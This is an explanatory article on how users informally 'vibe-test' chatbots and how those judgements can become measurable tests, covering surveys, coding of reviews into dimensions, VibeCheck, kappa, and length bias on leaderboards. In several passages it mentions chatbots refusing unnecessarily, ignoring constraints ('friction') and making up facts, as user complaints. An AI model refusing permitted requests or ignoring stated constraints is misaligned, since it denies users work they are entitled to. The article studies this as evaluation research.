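# How people judge chatbot replies, and how those judgements can be made into tests

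## How people compare chatbots informally

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to reply to whatever the user types (the prompt). Developers usually compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Many users instead judge a model by trying their own prompts on it and reading the replies, without a fixed test or score. This informal practice is called vibe-testing.

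*7-0 wipeout*, a comparison of ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 on the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, contains a typical example. The reviewer asked both models a chemistry question about a buffer, a solution that resists changes in acidity. Both correctly concluded that the dilute buffer in the question would be overwhelmed, so a benchmark that marks only the conclusion would have scored them equally. The reviewer preferred Claude's reply, which set out the quantities in a formal table and gave the mathematical definition of buffer capacity, and judged it "more academically sound".

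Another reviewer, or the same one on another day, may want something else from a correct answer. An older Tom's Guide article, *I tested ChatGPT o3-mini vs DeepSeek R1 vs Qwen 2.5*, opened with a puzzle about which of three switches controls which of three bulbs in another room. The reviewer found no error in any of the three explanations and chose Qwen 2.5's as "the easiest to follow", because it labelled the switches and numbered the steps. A beginner with the chemistry question might have applied the same standard and preferred the other reply.

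*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), the central study of vibe-testing, defines it as a practice in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. An output dimension is a quality by which users repeatedly judge replies, such as clarity. Itzhak and colleagues listed these dimensions from a survey and 40 public comparisons.

Professionals work this way too. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on top of language models, and 12 said they begin with informal "vibe checks". Only three could explain clearly what they do during one. The most orderly was the designer of a creative writing assistant, who ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each reply sounded like a real person speaking, and entered marks in a very large spreadsheet.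 The designer still described the result as "based on vibes". The marks are easy to compare in a spreadsheet, but a colleague could not reproduce them without knowing what earned a seven rather than a six.

### Terms for judging and agreement

The spreadsheet lacks a testable criterion, a rule that states what to run, what to observe in the reply and what counts as a pass, so that different people reach the same verdict. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish between the quality a team cares about, how the team measures it, and the threshold for "good enough". For example, accuracy is a quality, the F1 score (a common statistic for classification tasks) is one way to measure it, and "F1 above 0.95" is a threshold.

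For the chemistry question, a rule might be to run the prompt ten times and pass the model if at least nine replies contain both a table of quantities and a definition of buffer capacity. Two people applying the rule should agree. But they would also accept a reply that explained both items badly, so the rule covers only part of what the reviewer meant by "academically sound".

When nobody has written such a rule, people usually put two replies side by side and ask which is better. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which its reply is preferred. In the older Tom's Guide article, the reviewer ranked o3-mini above Qwen 2.5 on seven of nine prompts, a win rate of 78%. (The article's closing summary credits o3-mini with first place in five of seven challenges, which does not match its nine verdicts.) With only nine comparisons, a preference this large could arise by chance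 between two models the reviewer liked equally, since a fair coin tossed nine times gives seven or more heads about 9% of the time.

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena collect votes on a larger scale, with people choosing between two replies without knowing which models wrote them. A passage that Willison (2024) quoted on a blog suggested the word "vibemarking" for using such leaderboards to measure the experience of using a model. Researchers who cannot recruit enough people often use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare other models' replies.

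Any verdict of this kind raises the question of whether a second judge would have said the same. The raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide, because judges who guess also agree some of the time. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, illustrates this with coins: two observers who each sort patients into two groups by tossing a fair coin will agree in half the cases. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

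kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of replies from models A and B and give the same verdict on 70. If each judge picks A half the time, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.40. If both judges instead pick A 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 70 matching verdicts give a kappa of only 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.06. Almost all of their agreement then comes from both usually picking A rather than from the particular replies.

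The LLM judges that Itzhak and colleagues used agreed with one another 78% of the time on average, but their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.39 (using a version for more than two judges). By a widely used convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" and those from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate". These labels make a table of results easier to read, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses them, calls the categories arbitrary.

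### A survey of people who test models themselves

Itzhak and colleagues recruited 51 unpaid volunteers through social media sites such as X and Reddit. The group was very unlike the general public. About 47% described themselves as AI or machine-learning experts, another 47% as technical, and 6% as "somewhat technical". Of the volunteers, 92% used AI tools daily and 88% used them for coding.

Of these volunteers, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, 14% were not sure and 4% said they had not. This is weak evidence about how common the practice is, because a questionnaire headed "Vibe-Testing AI Systems" is likely to attract people who already do it.

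A larger share, 86%, had at least once found a model that felt significantly better or worse than its benchmark scores suggested. This question probably went only to the 44 people who reported at least some awareness of published scores, since its percentages fit 38 people out of 44. Another question asked how closely impressions match published results in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the 44 chose 5 or 6, and fewer than a quarter chose a number below the midpoint. The typical respondent seems to find benchmarks roughly right but remember exceptions.

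Respondents also answered three questions about what they do when they test a model, which aspects of a reply matter most to them, and what benchmarks fail to measure well. They could tick several answers to each. The table puts answers about the same quality side by side.

| Quality | Probe it when testing | Name it among what matters most | Say benchmarks miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | not offered | 91.8% | not offered |
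| Clarity | not offered | 59.2% | 27.3% |
| Fit with one's own work | 73.5% (try own tasks) | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Tone or style | 49.0% | 32.7% | 40.9% |
| Stability | 38.8% (rerun the same prompt) | 20.4% | 31.8% |
| Handling of ambiguity | 44.9% (give vague instructions) | 18.4% | 34.1% |

Itzhak and colleagues point out that people mostly probe the qualities they say benchmarks miss. The outer columns of the table support this, but the middle column fits less well. About 22 people test models with deliberately vague instructions, but only nine say that resolving ambiguity is among the things that matter most to them. Nineteen people rerun prompts to check stability, and ten rank it highly.

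One plausible reason is that users count some problems with ambiguity and stability as problems with correctness. If a model misreads a vague request, or solves a problem one day and fails it the next, the user ends up with a wrong answer and may describe the problem as inaccuracy. People may also test where they expect models to differ. A tester who assumes that every leading model will get a routine question right learns little by asking it, however much correctness matters. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it has so few respondents that the order of stability and ambiguity in the middle column depends on a single person. The 18% does not show that users hardly care how a model treats a vague request.

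None of the survey's three questions offered friction as an answer. Friction means that the model resists what the user wants by ignoring constraints, refusing wrongly or being hard to correct. Respondents could raise it only by writing it in under "other", so the survey gives no estimate of how many people test for friction or mind it. Its absence from the table doesn't show that it is unimportant.

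The survey's wording may have steered people in other ways. Before the first question, participants read that the study concerned patterns "not captured by standard benchmarks". They also read a definition of vibe-testing that listed usefulness for one's workflow, clarity, tone and the handling of ambiguity as qualities to notice. Most of these reappeared as answer options. Some respondents would surely have named them unprompted, but we can't tell from the survey how many.

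About half of the respondents improvise their test prompts each time, and only 10% keep a consistent set. People who improvise are comparing a new model's answers with what they remember of an old model's answers to different questions. There seems to be room for a tool that runs the same personal test on every model. Itzhak and colleagues report that 83% of respondents were interested in one, counting both the 33% who said they would use it and the 51% who answered "maybe".

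### Satisfaction across platforms

A second survey, from late 2025, asked people to rate whole products. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) collected 388 responses about seven platforms and asked users of each platform the same questions, including their overall satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. But the comparisons between platforms use only the 237 respondents from the second of two waves, and each platform's score comes from the smaller group who rated it.

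Claude averaged 3.80 (45 raters), ChatGPT 3.78 (139) and DeepSeek 3.78 (40), with no statistically significant difference among the three. Ratings did differ across the full set of seven platforms, mainly because Meta's Llama averaged only 2.95 (21 raters).

"No significant difference" is a weaker finding than "equally good". With groups of this size, and assuming each contains different people, the gap between Claude and ChatGPT could be about a third of a point in either direction. But many respondents rated several platforms. Of the 170 who gave complete usage data, 82% used two or more. Awan and colleagues used a test that treats the ratings as if they came from unrelated groups. Comparing each person's own ratings would have been more sensitive. Awan and colleagues also acknowledge that a five-point scale may squeeze the scores of moderately satisfied users together.

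This survey has much the same sampling problem as the smaller one. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through professional networks and Reddit communities about AI and productivity. Almost 80% of respondents used a chatbot daily or nearly every day, half were software developers or students, and three quarters lived in North America or South Asia. Readers can learn little from either survey about people who use a chatbot once a month.

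Chatbots with nearly identical average ratings can also be rated quite differently on particular kinds of task. Claude's users rated it 4.00 on technical and analytical tasks, while Gemini's users rated it 3.19, a statistically significant difference. Satisfaction with a product depends on more than the quality of its replies. ChatGPT's users, for example, rated its interface highest among their reasons for choosing it.

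The largest gap Awan and colleagues found was between two groups of ChatGPT users. Those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 on average, while those who had used another chatbot first rated it 2.82. They suggest that a person's first chatbot sets the standard for later ones. People who began with another chatbot may also have different needs, and researchers cannot separate the two explanations with a one-time survey. Either way, a satisfaction score depends on the user's history or needs as well as on the model.

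## How users' remarks are sorted into dimensions

Reviewers who publish comparisons usually explain why they liked or disliked a reply, which an overall satisfaction score does not record, but their wording varies. "Easiest to follow", "well structured" and "good explanation" may all describe the same quality. To identify these qualities, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons and sorted the reviewers' comments into a fixed list of dimensions.

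### From 40 reports to a fixed list

The collection consists of 20 YouTube reviews, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. Itzhak and colleagues searched for the names of models with comparison words such as "vs" and subjective phrases such as "feels" or "works better for me". They kept a report only if it named a specific model, described at least one concrete test and contained a qualitative judgement. They left out advertising and reports that discussed only benchmark scores.

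The Tom's Guide comparison with the light-switch puzzle, in which the reviewer called Qwen 2.5's explanation "the easiest to follow", is an example of how the sorting works. The article meets all three conditions. Itzhak and colleagues did not publish the labels given to it here, which are the ones the procedure would probably produce.

Itzhak and colleagues gave the reports to two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had picked by vibe-testing. They asked for every passage in which someone judged a model on a specific task in subjective terms. For each passage, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had to return a short quotation, the task, the models compared, the subjective words and a justification. From the Tom's Guide article, for example, they would return the verdict on Qwen 2.5, with "lateral thinking puzzle" as the task and "structured" and "easiest to follow" as the subjective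 words. Itzhak and colleagues then checked passages by hand, removing opinions that did not concern a particular task and correcting mistakes such as truncated quotations and remarks attached to the wrong model.

At this point each passage carries a loose description of the reviewer's criterion, perhaps "answer clarity" for the puzzle and "clear output" for a similar remark elsewhere. The language models proposed groupings for these descriptions, and the researchers drew up their own lists from reading the material. The researchers then compared the lists and revised them several times, merging overlapping categories, splitting broad ones and dropping those with little support. "Answer clarity" and "clear output" both ended up under "clarity".

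Once the list was fixed, a language model labelled every passage again, using only dimensions on the list. It had to quote the passage to support each label and leave out any label the text did not clearly support. For example, "easiest to follow" would justify the label "clarity" but probably not "cognitive load", which concerns how mentally taxing a reply is, because the reviewer never described the other two explanations as hard work.

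In the last step, Itzhak and colleagues gave a language model their draft definitions and the labelled passages, and asked it to find remarks that no dimension covered and dimensions that no remark supported. They used its answers to refine the definitions. The puzzle remark should be covered, since the definition of clarity includes readability and organisation.

The finished record shows that clarity mattered to this reviewer on this prompt, but not how much it affected the verdict or whether other readers would also have found Qwen's explanation the clearest.

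### What users vary in their prompts

Itzhak and colleagues name seven input dimensions, which are recurring ways users vary what they ask. The table illustrates each with a prompt from Tom's Guide's *I just tested ChatGPT-5.1 vs. Gemini 3*, an eleven-round comparison by the same reviewer.

| Input dimension | What the user varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | The kind of task | Writing a JavaScript function, or writing a short story |
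| Task complexity | The number of steps and requirements | A party plan with themes, a shopping list, a playlist and decorations |
| Real-world context | Whether the prompt describes a concrete situation | A bookshop owner whose seats are taken up by someone who never buys anything |
| Persona-based framing | The role, audience or tone requested | A fitness app "aimed at seniors" |
| Underspecification level | How much the prompt leaves unsaid | The party prompt asks for five themes but does not say which one to plan for |
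| Constraint tightness | How strict the rules are | An email of "exactly 150 words" |
| Reference availability | Whether the user supplies material to work from | An uploaded white paper about insomnia |

A single prompt usually combines several of these. The request for a 150-word email also specified a tone ("professional but warm") and a situation (a two-week project delay). A tester who changes all three at once cannot tell which change made one model look better than the other.

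### What users judge in replies

Itzhak and colleagues list eleven output dimensions for the other half of vibe-testing. Each appears below with a remark they give as typical, except trustworthiness, for which they describe the kind of remark without giving its wording.

| Output dimension | Typical remark |
|---|---|
| Comparison setup | "ran it twice" |
| Correctness | "it works" |
| Clarity | "easy to follow" |
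| Cognitive load | "too much at once" |
| Style or tone fit | "too formal" |
| Workflow fit | "I can paste this into my codebase" |
| Friction | "it kept insisting" |
| Ambiguity handling | "asked the right questions" |
| Reliability | "breaks with tiny changes" |
| Trustworthiness | a complaint about an unnecessary refusal |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | "felt robotic" |

Comparison setup does not belong with the other ten dimensions, which are qualities of a model's behaviour. Itzhak and colleagues include it because it concerns how users obtain and compare replies. But a person who "ran it twice" is describing a procedure, which makes the reply no better or worse. Including the category could also distort a count of remarks, because one of the phrases they list under it, "it was inconsistent across runs", is a judgement of reliability.

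### Gaps and overlaps

The list is a reasonable inventory of what reviewers mention, but it does not show how often they mention each thing. Itzhak and colleagues selected the 40 reports for concreteness and diversity, so if twice as many passages concerned tone as friction, that might only reflect which reports they chose. Their search phrases also favoured people who talk about how a model feels. One of the blog posts is called "Real-world LLM eval: clarity, tone, and friction", and someone on Reddit asks which model is "least frustrating" for daily work. Judging by their titles, two of the videos are about an image editor and a generator of virtual worlds rather than chatbots.

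The instructions given to the language models for extracting passages may have influenced the final list of dimensions. They gave clarity, tone, workflow fit, reliability and naturalness as examples of what to look for, and all five appear in the list, naturalness as part of anthropomorphism. The instructions did not fully determine the list, since verbosity and creativity were also examples and neither became a dimension. But a model told to look for remarks about clarity will tend to find them, so finding them is weak evidence that clarity was the right category. The final search for gaps could not reveal everything either, because it covered only the passages already extracted.

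Trying the list on a review is a simple way to look for gaps. In five of the nine verdicts in the light-switch article, the reviewer praised the winning reply for its depth, but none of the eleven dimensions is called depth or insight. Such praise might count towards correctness if the prompt asked for detail, as the photosynthesis prompt did, but the French Revolution prompt asked only for an analysis. In the newer comparison, the reviewer preferred Gemini's story as "more innovative and impactful", and originality has no obvious place on the list either.

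Itzhak and colleagues discuss a similar remark from another Tom's Guide article, in which the tester wanted an explanation for a non-technical audience in terms of cooking. They assign "detailed, methodical" to tone and "familiar and accessible" to workflow fit. Another reader could reasonably assign both to clarity.

Some remarks fit several dimensions. The reviewer of ChatGPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 uploaded a photo of a freezer and asked for meals using "only what's visible", but ChatGPT assumed butter, salt and soy sauce were also available. One coder might call this a failure of correctness, which includes meeting stated constraints. Another might choose friction because the model ignored an instruction, or ambiguity handling because it made a bad assumption. Friction also overlaps with workflow fit and trustworthiness, and Itzhak and colleagues replaced it with a narrower criterion for their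 coding experiment.

These overlaps matter less if different people resolve them the same way. Itzhak and colleagues describe their coding procedure but do not report the number of passages or a measure of agreement between coders. Kappa would be the natural choice because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when both coders rarely use a label such as "friction".

Itzhak and colleagues call their analysis "qualitative and exploratory". They list as a limitation that extraction by language models with manual checks restricts the scale of the work and "remains subjective".

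### Letting a program find the differences

Another approach is to start from the replies and have a program look for differences between two models. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues built such a program for *VibeCheck* (2024), a paper they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The models they compared are now far out of date, but the method shows what such a search can find.

The program describes each difference as an axis with a low and a high end, such as formal to friendly. For any prompt, a judge compares the replies of models A and B and gives a score of 1 if A's reply is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are similar or the axis does not apply. Dunlap and colleagues want an axis to meet three requirements:

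- It should be well-defined, meaning that different judges put the replies in the same order. Dunlap and colleagues measure this using kappa.
- It should be differentiating, meaning that one model is consistently higher than the other. The measure is the average score over all prompts, called the separability score. If A is friendlier on 45 of 100 prompts, B on 15, and the two are similar on 40, the score is (45 − 15) ÷ 100 = 0.30.
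- It should be user-aligned, meaning that it helps to predict which reply people prefer. Dunlap and colleagues give the example of a model that often uses the letter "e". This might distinguish it from another model, but users are unlikely to care.

In each round, the language model GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' replies, five at a time, and proposes axes on which the replies differ. The program keeps the axes that come up most often. Two cheaper language models then score a larger set of replies on each axis. Each judges every pair twice, with the order of the replies swapped, and the program counts a judge's verdict as 0 if it depends on the order. The program then drops axes with a kappa below 0.2 or a separability score below 0.05. It presumably ignores the sign of the separability score, since Dunlap and colleagues report axes with negative scores.

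The program next fits two statistical models to the scores. One predicts which chatbot wrote which reply, and the other predicts which reply the user preferred. GPT-4o then examines pairs that the first model got wrong and looks for axes that would have helped. Dunlap and colleagues usually ran three rounds.

The third requirement plays a smaller part than the other two. Dunlap and colleagues asked GPT-4o for informative axes and assumed that users would care about them, so the program does not drop an axis for failing to predict preferences. New rounds are also designed to tell the chatbots apart rather than to explain what people like.

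Dunlap and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena to compare Meta's Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was about as popular with voters despite lower scores on traditional benchmarks. The program found that Llama was more humorous, used more formatting and examples, and commented less on ethics, all of which correlated with higher user preference. Using ten axes it had discovered, the program could identify the chatbot 80% of the time and the preferred reply 61% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. With ten common axes that GPT-4o had listed without seeing the replies, the figures were 72% and 61%. Searching the replies for axes therefore helped to tell the chatbots apart but made little or no difference to predicting what people liked.

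Users tended to prefer replies with more humour and expressive emotion on writing prompts, and replies with less of both on scientific and technical ones. Dunlap and colleagues did not follow individual users across tasks, so different people may have written the two kinds of prompt. Still, the pattern fits Itzhak and colleagues' view that a quality can matter more in one test than in another.

Dunlap and colleagues report higher accuracy for some other comparisons, but these figures should be read with caution. On maths problems that GPT-4o and Llama 405B had both solved, the axes predicted the preferred reply 73% of the time. GPT-4o won 76% of these comparisons, so always picking GPT-4o would have done slightly better. Dunlap and colleagues also used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than people, to judge which reply was better, so GPT-4o was helping to grade its own replies.

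An earlier study by Guo and colleagues provides a better check on whether the program finds the differences that people notice. Its 200 annotators compared human answers with those of GPT-3.5 and arrived at ten differences, of which the program found eight by Dunlap and colleagues' count. Some of the matches are loose. For example, Dunlap and colleagues pair "GPT includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with the annotators' remark that GPT refuses questions outside its knowledge. One of the two differences it missed was that GPT may make up facts. To recognise this, a judge has to know or check the facts, whereas reading the answer is enough to recognise a formal tone.

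Agreement between judges is also an imperfect measure of how well-defined an axis is. Among the ten axes for Llama on Chatbot Arena, kappa was highest for the use of bold and italics (0.64) and lowest for the use of personal pronouns (0.32), even though a short script can count pronouns exactly. The low kappa probably has more to do with the language models that served as judges, or with how many pronouns count as "frequent", than with the quality itself.

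This method could hardly produce several of the dimensions that Itzhak and colleagues list. The program receives one reply per chatbot for each prompt, so it cannot detect that a chatbot answers differently when the user asks again. It also detects only differences between chatbots. If both ignored instructions equally often, the separability score would be close to zero and the axis would disappear, however much users minded. But the program can reveal habits that reviewers would not think to mention, such as one chatbot's frequent use of bold type.

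Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs can produce different axes. They also warn that an axis may predict preference without causing it. For instance, users might prefer a reply because it is accurate, while judges describe it as engaging.

More recent work has tried starting from people's own explanations. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), language models condense the reasons that people give for their choices into a small set of dimensions, each with a name, a summary, and a low and a high end. Language models then compare the options two at a time on each dimension. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry–Luce model turns the results into a score for every option. If two options score a and b, the estimated chance that the first ranks higher is

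1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. This places options on a graded scale, whereas VibeCheck records only higher, lower or similar. The aim is to find dimensions that everyone shares, on which a researcher can then model each person's preferences. But stated reasons, like the remarks Itzhak and colleagues collected, can reveal only what people can put into words.

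### Reasons that go together in a survey

Researchers can also ask people to rate a list of qualities and see which ratings rise and fall together. Awan and colleagues surveyed chatbot users, asking how important nine reasons were for choosing each platform, and then calculated correlations between the ratings. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

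Eight of the nine reasons fell into two clusters. The first, which Awan and colleagues call "product quality", contains answer quality, value for money, speed, suitability for work tasks and interface design. The average correlation among these reasons was 0.45. The second, "external factors", contains recommendations from other people, discounts and the platform's content policy, with an average correlation of 0.40. Correlations between reasons in different clusters were weaker, at 0.20 to 0.35. The ninth reason, the ability to handle material such as images as well as text, was in neither cluster.

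The division is tentative. The correlations appear to come from 139 people's ratings of ChatGPT, and in a sample that size, a measured correlation of 0.40 could plausibly reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.53. A reason near the boundary might easily fall into another group in a new sample. Awan and colleagues judged the sample too small for factor analysis, the usual statistical method for finding such groups, and describe the clusters only as a pattern in the data. All the correlations they mention are positive, perhaps partly because some people give high marks to everything.

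A survey like this also cannot reveal a reason that nobody thought to include. The single item "answer quality" covers almost everything that Itzhak and colleagues divide into correctness, clarity, tone and so on, so the clusters provide no evidence for or against those distinctions.

In the survey, however, speed and value for money belong to the same cluster as answer quality, and the list by Itzhak and colleagues contains neither. Their method probably made both easy to miss, because they extracted only judgements about a particular task. In the light-switch article, for example, the reviewer introduced Qwen 2.5 as fast and free to use, but none of the nine verdicts mentions speed or price. The text of a reply also doesn't show how long it took to arrive. Someone who uses a chatbot all day may well choose a slightly less clear answer that comes at once, but none of the eleven dimensions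 covers that reason.

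## Clarity, mental effort, tone, fit with the user's work and seeming human

A user can usually judge six of the output dimensions from a single reply: correctness, clarity, cognitive load, style or tone fit, workflow fit and anthropomorphism.

One small programming task can illustrate all six. The model has to write a Python function that checks whether two whole numbers differ in exactly one bit (one of the 0s and 1s in which a computer stores a number). For example, 13 is 1101 and 9 is 1001, so they differ only in the second bit from the left. Itzhak and colleagues had language models rewrite this task for four invented users, ranging from a beginner to an advanced developer. The definitions and remarks in the table follow theirs, but the replies are made up.

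| Quality | Meaning | Typical remark | A reply that has it | A reply that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The reply does what the task requires and keeps to the stated constraints | "it is wrong" | The function returns True for 13 and 9, and False for 5 and 5 | The function returns True for 5 and 5, which do not differ at all |
| Clarity | The intended reader finds the reply readable and well organised | "jumps around" | It gives the idea, then the code, then an example | It explains the last line of code before saying what the function does |
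| Cognitive load | How much mental effort the reply demands | "dumped details" | Low load: it introduces one new operation and tries it on 13 and 9 | High load: it introduces five operations in one paragraph |
| Style or tone fit | The writing has the manner that the user requested or would expect | "sounds like marketing" | A note for a code review describes the method in two plain sentences | The same note calls the function "a game-changer" |
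| Workflow fit | The user can put the reply to use in their own work with little extra effort | "not actionable" | The function has the name and inputs that the user's program expects | It describes a method but contains no code |
| Anthropomorphism | The reply feels as if a person wrote it | "too template-y" | It picks up a detail of the user's project | It restates the question and ends with a stock offer of further help |

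Users normally want replies that take less mental effort. It is not clearly good or bad for a chatbot to seem human, since some people want that and others don't.

### Telling similar qualities apart

The usual proxy for correctness is a set of tests, in which a program runs the function on chosen numbers and compares the results with known answers. Tests miss errors in cases that nobody thought to include. For example, a function meant to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit might instead check whether they differ in at most one. It would give the right answer for 13 and 9, which differ in one bit, and for 2 and 4, which differ in two. It would give the wrong answer for 5 and 5, but the tests would only reveal this if they included a pair of equal numbers.

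For clarity, researchers often use a readability formula. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Compare two ways of explaining the function:

- "XOR the two, then check for a power of two." This has 10 words and 12 syllables, which gives a grade of about 2.5.
- "Compare the binary representations of the two integers and count the positions where the digits differ." This has 16 words and 29 syllables, which gives a grade of about 12.

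A beginner would probably find the second much clearer, because understanding the first requires knowing what XOR does (it marks the bits in which two numbers differ). The formula also doesn't account for order, so someone could shuffle a reply's sentences into nonsense without changing its grade.

Readability formulas do not predict preferences well either. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots. After controlling for length, formatting and other text features, the study found that scores from two of its three readability formulas had no significant association with winning, and scores from the third had only a small one. But voters were choosing the better reply overall, so this does not directly test whether the formulas measure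 clarity.

A clear reply can still take a lot of mental effort to read. The beginner's version of the bit task requires an explanation before each block of code, a recap, a link to survey statistics, some small experiments and a closing reflection. A model could make all of this easy to follow with sensible headings and still give the reader too much to absorb at once. In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, LLM judges often preferred the small model GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-5.1 for clarity, but preferred GPT-5.1 for cognitive load. GPT-OSS-20B tended to write long, tutor-like replies, while GPT-5.1 tended to write short ones that concentrated on the solution.

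A tester can estimate cognitive load by counting the new concepts in a reply. The count depends on the reader, since XOR is new to a beginner but not to a developer. Counting also ignores how hard each concept is and how it is presented. Six ideas spread over a page, each with an example, may take less effort than two packed into one sentence.

A reply can have the wrong tone even when everything else about it is right. The developer's version of the task asks for a reply "written as you would for code review, with no extra commentary". If the model returns a flawless function but opens by congratulating the user on a great question, the tone is wrong. A script can check for greetings, exclamation marks and emoji, but it will miss a condescending reply that contains none of them.

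The formal-to-friendly axis in VibeCheck, a program by Dunlap and colleagues, measures a reply's tone but not whether that tone suits the task. They suggest that someone might pick the friendlier Llama for customer service and the more formal Claude for coding. A friendlier score is an advantage in the first job and possibly a drawback in the second.

Good tone does not guarantee a usable reply. In the version for an intermediate learner, the user already has an unfinished function called differ_by_one_bit, which should return True or False. A model might reply warmly and patiently with a program that asks the user to type in two numbers and then prints "Yes!" The learner would have to rename the function, change how it receives the numbers and make it return a value instead of printing one.

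Those three edits are a reasonable stand-in for poor workflow fit, but the number of edits can be misleading. One wrong character may take an hour to find, while renaming a function in ten places takes seconds. Some users also rewrite usable text because they prefer their own wording. It is easier to check whether a reply follows the requested format. The version for an AI researcher requires the function to return intermediate values along with the answer. A script can confirm that it does (a later section covers such checks for code), but it can't test whether the values are useful to the researcher.

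Tone and anthropomorphism are easy to confuse. Itzhak and colleagues list "too robotic" as a typical remark about tone and "felt robotic" as one about anthropomorphism. But tone doesn't determine whether a reply seems human. A lawyer's letter is formal but obviously written by a person, and a chatbot can be chatty and still feel mechanical. Counting stock phrases, or openings that recur from one reply to the next, would catch some mechanical writing, but it would also flag replies written by many human customer service agents. Anthropomorphism may be the hardest of the six to pin down, since the judges Itzhak and colleagues compared agreed about it hardly more than chance would predict.

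### What readers perceive and what a program can count

Stand-ins like these are often only weakly related to the impressions they are meant to capture. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested several of them in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants rated replies from 21 models, then scored the reply they had preferred on qualities such as helpfulness and factuality.

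Chen and colleagues, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words to approximate "factual and informative". The count had almost no association with how factual and informative people found a reply (0.01, where 0 means none). For helpfulness they measured how similar the reply was in meaning to the prompt, with the same result. Length was more closely associated with people's judgements than either measure, although nobody had chosen it to represent a quality. Longer replies seemed more factual and informative (0.09), and replies with lists and headings seemed more helpful (0.07), but these associations are also weak.

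The participants had also said beforehand which qualities mattered to them. People who put more weight on a quality did not give higher ratings to replies that scored well on its stand-in, but they tended to favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. Their stated priorities apparently reflected real preferences, but the stand-ins did not measure those qualities well.

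### How length and formatting distort comparisons

Length confounds comparisons of replies because it can sway the reader and also tends to accompany the quality the tester is asking about. If the longer of two replies wins on clarity, it may be clearer, perhaps because it includes an example, but the reader may also have taken its length as a sign of care.

In PRISM, people rated replies from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues found that, among replies to the same prompt, a reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after allowing for which model wrote it and for other features of the text. The same increase in lists and headings went with a score 1.93 points higher. Later in each conversation, participants compared two replies from the same model, and longer replies still scored higher, by 1.84 points.

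Replies that are much longer than their rivals tend to win more votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes by users of the company's chat application. A reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.) These are raw figures, so they partly reflect which models write long replies. Users also tended to prefer the reply that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they saw the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

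Longer replies are not always better, so a preference for length can favour worse answers. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical cases were systematically longer, while preference was negatively associated with the criteria most critical to safety.

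Asking about each quality separately may not be enough to get separate judgements. When *Style Over Substance* tried this, LLM judges' evaluations improved significantly, particularly on factual accuracy, but crowd workers' evaluations did not. People impressed by a long reply may give it higher marks for everything.

The problem can also affect training, because developers use people's preferences to train models. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% biased data was enough to create a significant bias.

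### How leaderboards adjust for style

Chatbot Arena's adjustment is the best-documented attempt to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the organisation that ran the leaderboard at the time, adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula introduced earlier:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + s))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and s is the advantage that A gets from the style of its reply. To calculate s, LMSYS compared the replies on length and on the number of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the replies by their total. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens (20 ÷ 60 = 0.33) than between replies of 500 and 520 (20 ÷ 1,020 = 0.02). LMSYS then put the features on a common scale and used a statistical procedure to find the model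 strengths and the weight of each style feature that best fit the votes.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If chatbot A's replies are one unit longer than chatbot B's on the common scale, and A wins 60% of the votes, the natural logarithm of A's odds is ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of this. The remaining 0.156 corresponds to A winning about 54% of the votes if the replies were equally long.

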